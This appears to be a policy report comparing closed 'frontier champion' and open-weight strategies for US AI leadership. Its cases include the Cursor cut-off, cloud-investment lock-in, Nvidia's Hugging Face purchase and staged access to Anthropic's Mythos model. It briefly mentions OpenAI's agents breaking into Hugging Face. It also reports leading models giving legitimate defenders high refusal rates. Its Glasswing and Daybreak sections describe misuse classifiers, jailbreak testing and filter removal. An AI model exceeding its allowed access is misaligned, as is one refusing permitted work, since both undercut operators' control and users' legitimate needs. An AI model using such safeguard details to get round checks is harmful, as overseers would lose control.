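# A few leading AI firms or an open ecosystem: the choice of strategy for US leadership in AI

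## Two strategies for US leadership in AI

The United States has two broad strategies for seeking leadership in artificial intelligence. They differ over who should hold *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and on what terms. Under a *frontier-champion strategy*, a few leading firms build and control these models, while the government supervises or backs the firms. Under an *open-ecosystem strategy*, developers publish models for anyone to download, and the government widens access to computing power ("compute") and to shared tests so that smaller players can use and check the models. Hardly anyone holds either strategy in pure form, and several of the largest companies practise both at once.

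### Weights, and what a download changes

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a *closed model* shares them only with hosts it authorises, and everyone else uses the model through a service.

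Suppose a medical clinic wants software that turns doctors' dictation into notes. If it subscribes to a closed model, it sends each dictation to the host's servers and gets the notes back. The host can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests, replace the model with a newer version or close the clinic's account. If the clinic downloads an open-weight model instead, the dictations don't have to leave the building. The clinic can train the model further on its own past notes (*fine-tuning*) and keep using the same version whatever the developer decides. It can also remove the model's refusals, connect it to other software so that it acts without supervision, and give copies to anyone. None of the controls that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists for a model's host, from rate limits to discontinuing the model, works on a downloaded copy.

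The clinic would have to choose a modest model, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the AI-safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. As a result, far fewer people can run one of these models than can download it.

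Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, compares the two arrangements to renting and owning in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The comparison fits the clinic's position fairly well. But the owner of an open-weight model can give away free copies of it, which the owner of a house cannot do, and the other side worries about those copies.

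### The ground between closed and open

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models. At the first and most closed level, only the developer can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through an app. At the third, other companies' software can query it through an interface (an API), and at the fourth, customers can fine-tune it through such an interface. The developer first releases the weights at the fifth level. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

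Politicians and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires an account of the training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts sixteen notable open releases, none of which provides one. Meta releases its Llama models under restrictive licences and without their training code. With only the weights, researchers can probe a finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

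One firm can release some models openly and keep others closed. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, finds that American developers generally have little commercial reason to publish the weights of strong models, but names Google's Gemma series and OpenAI's open models as exceptions. Meta launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* concludes that policymakers should value both open and closed models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Few people object to a downloadable model that drafts clinic notes, so the current dispute is fairly narrow and concerns models at or near the frontier.

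### The case for a few supervised firms

Supporters of the frontier-champion strategy begin with the advantage of being first. *2028* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of the company's own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. In Anthropic's view, if a Chinese lab had built such a model earlier, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. The company therefore wants the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months, and proposes tighter controls on chip exports and action against *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, to secure that lead.

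On this view, a lead also gives firms and governments time to be cautious. When a rival is close behind, firms feel pressure to release models before they finish testing them, and governments hesitate to impose rules that might slow their firms down. If something goes wrong after release, a firm that hosts its model can still cut off the user or repair the safeguard.

The strategy has three main instruments. The first is staged access, which gives a powerful model to selected users first and to a wider public later. This is usually called *trusted access* when verified users get capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else. The second is security measures that protect the model weights from theft. The third is supervision, in which officials or outside testers examine the models of a small, manageable number of firms.

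Security matters more to a closed strategy than its place in the list suggests. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove the safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open model can. Bengio and colleagues point out that a theft might also lack all the precautions of a deliberate open release. With weak security, a closed strategy could therefore give the most dangerous actors the same access as an open release.

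Supervision also changes the firms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how company rules that tie dangerous capabilities to monitoring and trusted access bring corporate and state governance closer together. It objects that Anthropic too often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should preserve a decisive advantage. The objection seems fair, because a reader can accept the need for governance and still doubt that a few incumbents should be the ones to benefit.

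Anthropic does not, however, advocate this strategy in its pure form. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected such bans on the company's behalf. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

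### The case for spreading the models

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes the opposing case most fully. Its many co-signatories include Nvidia and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. The letter argues that American leadership should be judged more by how far AI spreads into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than by any one frontier model. Most everyday tasks do not need a frontier model, it argues, so organisations should be free to choose a cheaper one and adapt it. It adds that customers who can run a model on their own machines are less dependent on its supplier, and that having many model suppliers also increases competition among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications.

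Supporters of an open ecosystem also argue that it is safer. Outsiders cannot see inside a closed model and may not notice when it fails, and if a country relies on only a few such models, each one is a single point of failure. When a model's weights are open, many teams can look for flaws and fix them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that a variety of open models makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information or services.

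Publishing weights is only one part of this strategy. The signatories also ask for more compute for startups and researchers, for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and for restraint in regulating open models. Chan suggests financial or other incentives for American labs that develop open models alongside their proprietary ones, and he wants large-scale compute for university researchers, who have far less of it than industry researchers. NOTUS's *Unlike Giant Companies, Many Small Businesses Can't Afford AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues for public compute on the grounds that if only a few companies can pay for the infrastructure, only those companies will have a say in how AI develops. Open weights without compute would leave that problem largely unsolved.

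Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Amodei doubts this, and here the two sides do disagree. The letter's argument draws on cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a vulnerability and patch it. Amodei's main counter-example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to organise. Both could be right about their own field. If so, no single answer covers all open models, and policymakers have to consider what a given model can do.

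Each side's arguments match its financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models need, while Anthropic and OpenAI would give away what they charge for if they published the weights of their frontier models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not prove any of them wrong.

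### Three meanings of leadership

The disagreement is partly about what "leadership" means. It can mean having the best model, or having the most widely used AI at home and abroad, so that other people's products and habits develop around American systems. It can also mean security, which is the ability to use AI for national defence and to withstand its misuse or failure.

Anthropic divides the AI contest with China into four fronts (intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience) and ranks intelligence first because it expects model capability to drive the others. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races and consider the US position far more precarious in the other four than in the sprint towards AI that surpasses humans. The think tank CEPA says that who is winning "depends on what you measure".

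These meanings of leadership can conflict. A country could restrict access to the world's best model and find that most of the world builds on someone else's. It could also supply the models everyone uses and, in doing so, give dangerous capabilities to people it doesn't want to have them. Security is the hardest of the three to define because both camps claim it. One camp takes it to mean limiting dangerous capabilities to a few firms, while the other takes it to mean never depending on so few.

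### Four risks

The risks of the two strategies overlap somewhat, although critics usually associate lock-in and concentrated failure with the frontier-champion strategy, and irreversible release and fragmentation with the open-ecosystem strategy.

*Lock-in* occurs when a customer or state cannot leave a supplier without heavy cost. A business that has fitted its software, data and staff training to one hosted model may accept higher prices or worse terms because moving would cost more. Lock-in also reduces *contestability*, which is how easily a new or smaller supplier can enter a market and take customers from the leaders.

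*Concentrated failure* happens when one fault, attack or order disables or compromises many users because they share a supplier. Open models can also fail together. Tse and colleagues warn that where a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one spreads to everything built on it.

*Irreversible release* is the publication of model weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. A hosting platform can stop many casual users by taking a model down, but stored copies remain. A developer can therefore correct a mistaken decision to keep a model closed, but not a mistaken decision to release it.

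*Fragmentation* is the splitting of models, rules or suppliers into many versions that no one can patch or oversee together. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix, but each user decides whether to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that no one can monitor the copies centrally and that their spread and effects are hard to track.

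How much irreversibility should count depends on a release's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. This risk is smaller if a comparable model is already available for download. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Bengio and colleagues caution, however, that small additions accumulate, so the total risk can keep rising even when each release looks acceptable compared with the previous one.

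### Ten cases

Ten cases from 2025 and 2026 help test these arguments. Each involves a choice by an American firm or public body, or a foreign release that limits such choices, and each bears on a claim that one side makes with some confidence. Because the cases are not a random sample, they can show that a danger is real or that an instrument works in one setting, but not how often. Cloud partnerships, together with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor, bear on lock-in and on whether rivals can enter the market. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, is a trial of staged access. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 concerns concentrated failure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which raises doubts about whether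 closed developers can contain their own systems and questions about what defenders need. OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models shows how far a developer can measure danger before publishing weights, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much the United States gains by withholding its own. According to CNN's *Open vs. closed*, the White House has left open models out of its voluntary pre-release review, an exemption that tests rules based on the form of release. The National AI Research Resource is a test of public compute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is a test of whether firms and government can share model testing. The last case, a proposed legal safe harbor, bears on whether *differentiated safeguards*, protections that vary with a model's capability, form of release and users,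 could combine the two strategies.

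## Cloud partnerships and the Cursor cut-off: can rivals enter the market?

The coding tool Cursor became popular partly because it let users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar tools from Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor.

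In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it was cutting off Cursor because it did not trust Musk's companies. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice the contract permitted, and said Cursor would get no new models before then, which ruled out Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

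Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists several ways for Cursor's users to work around the cut-off. They could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor, but they would pay for it separately and it would not work for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, or switch to Claude, Cursor's own models or those of another supplier.

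Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026), he wrote that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reported that Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude within Cursor.

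The 5% figure comes from an interested party, and it measures traffic rather than dependence. A developer might send OpenAI only a few requests a week and still need it for those. Even so, Cursor seems to have been in little danger, because it had several suppliers and a new owner with its own models and data centres. But a startup that had built its product on one model would have had ten or eleven weeks to rebuild it.

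OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. The consultancy IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turns access to models into a competitive tool and strengthens Codex. The workarounds fit that reading, since two of the three make Cursor's users direct customers of OpenAI. They also fit OpenAI's account, because a direct contract with each user gives it more control than a bulk contract with a company it distrusts. Whichever motive mattered more, a model supplier that also sells applications was able to cut off a competing application when that application changed owners. No official ordered the cut-off, unlike the Fable 5 shutdown, and American antitrust law rarely requires a firm to supply a competitor.

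### What the cloud companies got for their money

OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves customers of larger firms. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

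The developers promised to spend much of this money on cloud services from the same companies that had invested it. Anthropic, for example, reportedly committed in 2023 to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. The developers got discounted computing power, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers, which a new firm would struggle to find elsewhere.

In return, the developers accepted limits on whom they could deal with. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and more than one partnership restricted the developer's dealings with other clouds. At least one contained a parity clause, which barred the developer from launching a new model on its own service before it was on its partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its direct customers. Such a clause removes one of the main ways a developer could win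 customers away from its investor's platform.

Leaving a cloud provider was also difficult for technical reasons. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out chips that they designed and that no other cloud offers. A developer that relies on these chips has to switch chips when it switches clouds, and rewrite the software that connects its models to the hardware. Some clouds also charge customers to move their data out.

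The staff found that cloud partners could see AI developers' confidential revenue figures and customer counts, and in some cases their model designs and development methods. At least one cloud partner planned to train its own models on its partner developer's outputs. All three cloud companies also build models that compete with those of the developers they fund. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on the work itself.

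Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs. Two commissioners disagreed in part, as the title of Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called the study a "nothing-burger". The staff found no illegality, but they did not look for any. They heard only from the five companies and wrote that judging competition would also require evidence from other firms.

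Enforcement against the partnerships has been light. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and closed both. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. The companies changed some terms themselves. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which made it easier for OpenAI to add suppliers. But OpenAI also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which made it harder to leave Microsoft.

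### When the threat of entry is enough

Customers can be served well even in a market with few firms. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig made the classic argument for this in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). If outsiders can enter a market cheaply and leave it without loss, a leader that overcharges will attract an entrant. The entrant undercuts the leader, takes some of its customers, and sells up when the leader lowers its price. A leader that expects this keeps its price close to cost from the start, even if nobody ever enters. Airlines were the favourite example, because an airline that abandons a route can fly the aircraft elsewhere.

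The argument depends on *sunk costs*, the part of an entrant's spending that it cannot recover if it leaves. If serving a customer costs *c* a month and the leader charges *p*, an entrant that wins *q* customers and keeps them for *T* months before the leader responds earns (*p* − *c*) × *q* × *T*. It will enter only if it expects to earn more than its sunk cost, *S*. The leader can therefore charge up to *c* + *S*/(*qT*) without attracting entry, and that limit falls to *c* when *S* is zero.

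If a newcomer must sink $100 million to compete for a million customers, and the leader takes ten months to respond, the leader can charge each customer $10 a month above cost without attracting entry. If it can respond within one month, that margin rises to $100 a month. Critics of the theory have long made this point, since most firms can change a price faster than a newcomer can build a business. It applies with some force to AI, where a developer can cut the price of a hosted model in an afternoon.

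Most of what an AI developer spends on training is a sunk cost. A training run uses up computing time and leaves behind a set of weights, which lose value quickly once someone releases a better model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so each new entrant risks more than the previous one.

Whether spending on chips can be recovered depends on who owns them. In an internal document that FTC staff quote, one cloud company told its decision-makers that its commitment to an AI partner carried little risk, because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. The partner owes the agreed spending whether or not its models sell, so its cost is largely sunk. In late 2023, many developers had to wait months for chips, and one cloud company admitted internally that it was turning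 startups away.

Data lies in between. A developer can reuse licensed text or specially written examples in its next model, but it will have trouble reselling them. The large cloud companies start with an advantage because their search engines, office software and other products already produce data that outsiders cannot collect. At least one of these companies planned to let its partner use some of that data.

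Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models in its cloud catalogue in 2024, so a newcomer can get listed. But the owner of a catalogue sees which models customers use and sells its own models beside them. It is harder to get customers into the habit of using a model and to connect it to their software, and a developer that leaves the market loses those connections.

Entrants have one good way to recover their costs, which is to sell the company. Cursor's founders started it in 2022 and sold it four years later for $60 billion. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of the startups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept without buying the companies outright. The prospect of such a deal encourages people to start companies, but each deal also removes an independent competitor, or at least its best people, and usually gives them to a firm that was already large. Antitrust officials can't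 easily preserve that encouragement and also keep the entrants independent, because blocking every purchase would make entry riskier and allowing every purchase would let the incumbents absorb the entrants.

### How secure the leaders are

The largest firms have high market shares. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Those figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI chips. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

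Menlo's earlier estimates weaken the case for lock-in, though. For 2023, Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% and Anthropic's at 12%. If these numbers are even roughly right, the leader lost almost half its share in two years, which could hardly have happened if business customers were unable to switch. Google also took the technical lead from OpenAI in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which also suggests that a leader has little time to exploit an advantage.

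Prices have fallen even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A monopolist with captive customers would have had little reason to cut its price that much.

This is good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence that new firms can enter the market, because the firms that overtook OpenAI were Google and a company that Google and Amazon finance. xAI did enter, but its founder, Elon Musk, could pay for enormous data centres. A buyer of AI services today can probably rely on three or four firms to compete for its business, but it can't count on a fifth appearing if those firms begin to behave alike. The price figures are also for an old level of capability, and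 the best model can stay expensive while last year's becomes almost free.

### What a concentration index leaves out

Open-weight models make it easier for firms to enter the hosting business. A firm can download a model, rent chips by the hour and start selling. If it fails, it can stop renting, so its sunk costs are small. Hosting is therefore much closer to Baumol's ideal market than training is.

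The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, shows the effect of new entrants. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose four suppliers of AI services have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal-sized hosts of open models then enter and take a quarter of the market, drawing customers from the four suppliers in proportion to their size. The suppliers now have 30%, 22.5%, 15% and 7.5%, each host has 2.5%, and the index falls to 1,750.

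On paper the market is no longer highly concentrated. But suppose that all ten hosts offer the same model, which the largest of the four suppliers published. Counting each sale under the firm that trained the model gives a very different result:

| Way of counting | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four suppliers, before entry | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| By host, after entry | 30, 22.5, 15, 7.5 and ten hosts with 2.5 each | 1,750 |
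| By developer of the model, after entry | 55, 22.5, 15, 7.5 | 3,812.5 |

Customers in this market can choose between eleven hosts of the same model, so no host can charge much above cost or lock them in. But the ten new firms don't need to know how to train a model or own the computers to do it. If the largest supplier keeps its next model closed, the hosts can only go on selling the old one. The index measures how current sales are divided among firms and leaves out the money, chips and skilled people needed to train the next model.

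### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Companies that host open models also need a source of models and chips to run them on. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the platform, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, and users had shared at least 3 million models. Nvidia already has the largest share of the AI chip market. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push into the software and tools around those chips.

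Nvidia sells chips, so it has good commercial reasons to keep Hugging Face open. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the platform would stay open to models, clouds and computing platforms from the whole industry and would not require Nvidia's chips. In a post quoted in HotHardware's *It's Official*, he added that Nvidia could improve the platform's reliability and safety.

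The Justice Department has nevertheless asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report that NDTV carried in October as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers. The inquiry is part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* adds that officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and other processors.

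The owner could give itself an advantage over competitors without closing the platform. It could make the software for its own chips the default, test new models on those chips first or show them higher in search results. It could also track which models people download and which hardware they choose, and so learn about its competitors' business, much as the cloud companies learned about OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But model files are easy to copy, and a rival site could offer the most popular ones within days. The rival would have more difficulty reproducing the millions of smaller models, the discussions and the links from other people's software, which are the reasons developers go to Hugging Face.

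Chips are a tighter bottleneck than the platform. Much AI software uses Nvidia's CUDA system, which works only with Nvidia's chips, so a host that wants to change supplier has to adapt its software as well as buy new hardware. Google, Broadcom and AMD are building alternatives, so other very large companies, at least, can challenge Nvidia's position. But AMD relies on the same Taiwanese manufacturer as Nvidia. If a hundred independent hosts rent from three clouds that buy mostly from one chip designer, they could all face the same price rise or shortage at once.

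Regulators have examined these ties for years but done little about them. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, notes that Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. He also describes efforts to restrain Nvidia as largely stalled. The FTC cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel without explaining why, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns*.

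Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, which leaves the Justice Department time to ask for binding conditions. Jensen Huang's resignation in November gave it a reason to do so. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported concern among developers about whether a new chief executive would share his enthusiasm for open models. Nvidia's board reinstated him within weeks, but the platform's users had seen how much the promise of openness depended on Huang, who had made it.

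## Project Glasswing: a powerful model kept to chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker can exploit, in their own systems and in widely shared open-source code before other developers had models as capable.

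In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to it and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, so they never held its weights. They agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

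Mythos Preview had already found some old flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers fixed both flaws before the announcement. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the written details that lets outsiders check later that the company has not changed them.

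### Ten thousand flaws and a queue for repairs

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6.

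In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The Firefox figures are weak evidence against his claim about Mythos, because Mozilla was searching a different version of the browser each time. He is largely right about the withheld details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders cannot check most of its claims until someone patches them.

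Its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to check. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these by May. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

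The queue has grown since then. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November and knew of 629 patches. These figures cover every severity and all Claude models, so they are not directly comparable with those of May. In May, Anthropic could explain the low number of patches by noting that most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before publication. By November, that explained much less of the shortfall. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports after such a review.

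In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger after about five months. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202. Of the flaws Anthropic had revealed, 18 had been fixed before it reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The outside reviewers' figures in May showed a similar pattern, so the model probably overrates severity.

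Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. The claim and the ledger could both be accurate, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real if the reviewers confirm it, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

None of these counts covers the partners' own products, where repairs may well have gone faster because companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for a volunteer. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. That counts against exclusive access, although Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were.

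### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, named Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the newcomers.

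A week later Anthropic launched one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. They differ in their *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable as related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic switches off the cyber classifiers for Mythos.

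Anthropic can also combine safeguards in other ways. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers have to qualify for the dangerous abilities but do not pay extra for them. A developer cannot restrict abilities to selected customers this way if anyone can download the model's weights.

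According to Anthropic, the classifiers step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. At launch, though, most requests in chemistry and biology went to the weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

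The timing of the launch deserves some suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June it announced that it had them. The company had worked on them for months, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Still, Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards became adequate.

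Access widened further in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for anything else. This is a clever compromise, because customers can get fixes without talking to the model, which a criminal would have to do to get an attack. It helps less with penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses and need the model to do things that look criminal.

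### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from some general models for verified defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many legitimate defenders had been facing high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models.

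Removing a filter may not be enough, because the model's own training is a second barrier. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together, to measure their willingness rather than their skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general model, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access, which left the second barrier in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI's cyber models thus have different weights from its general ones, whereas Mythos and Fable differ only in their safeguards.

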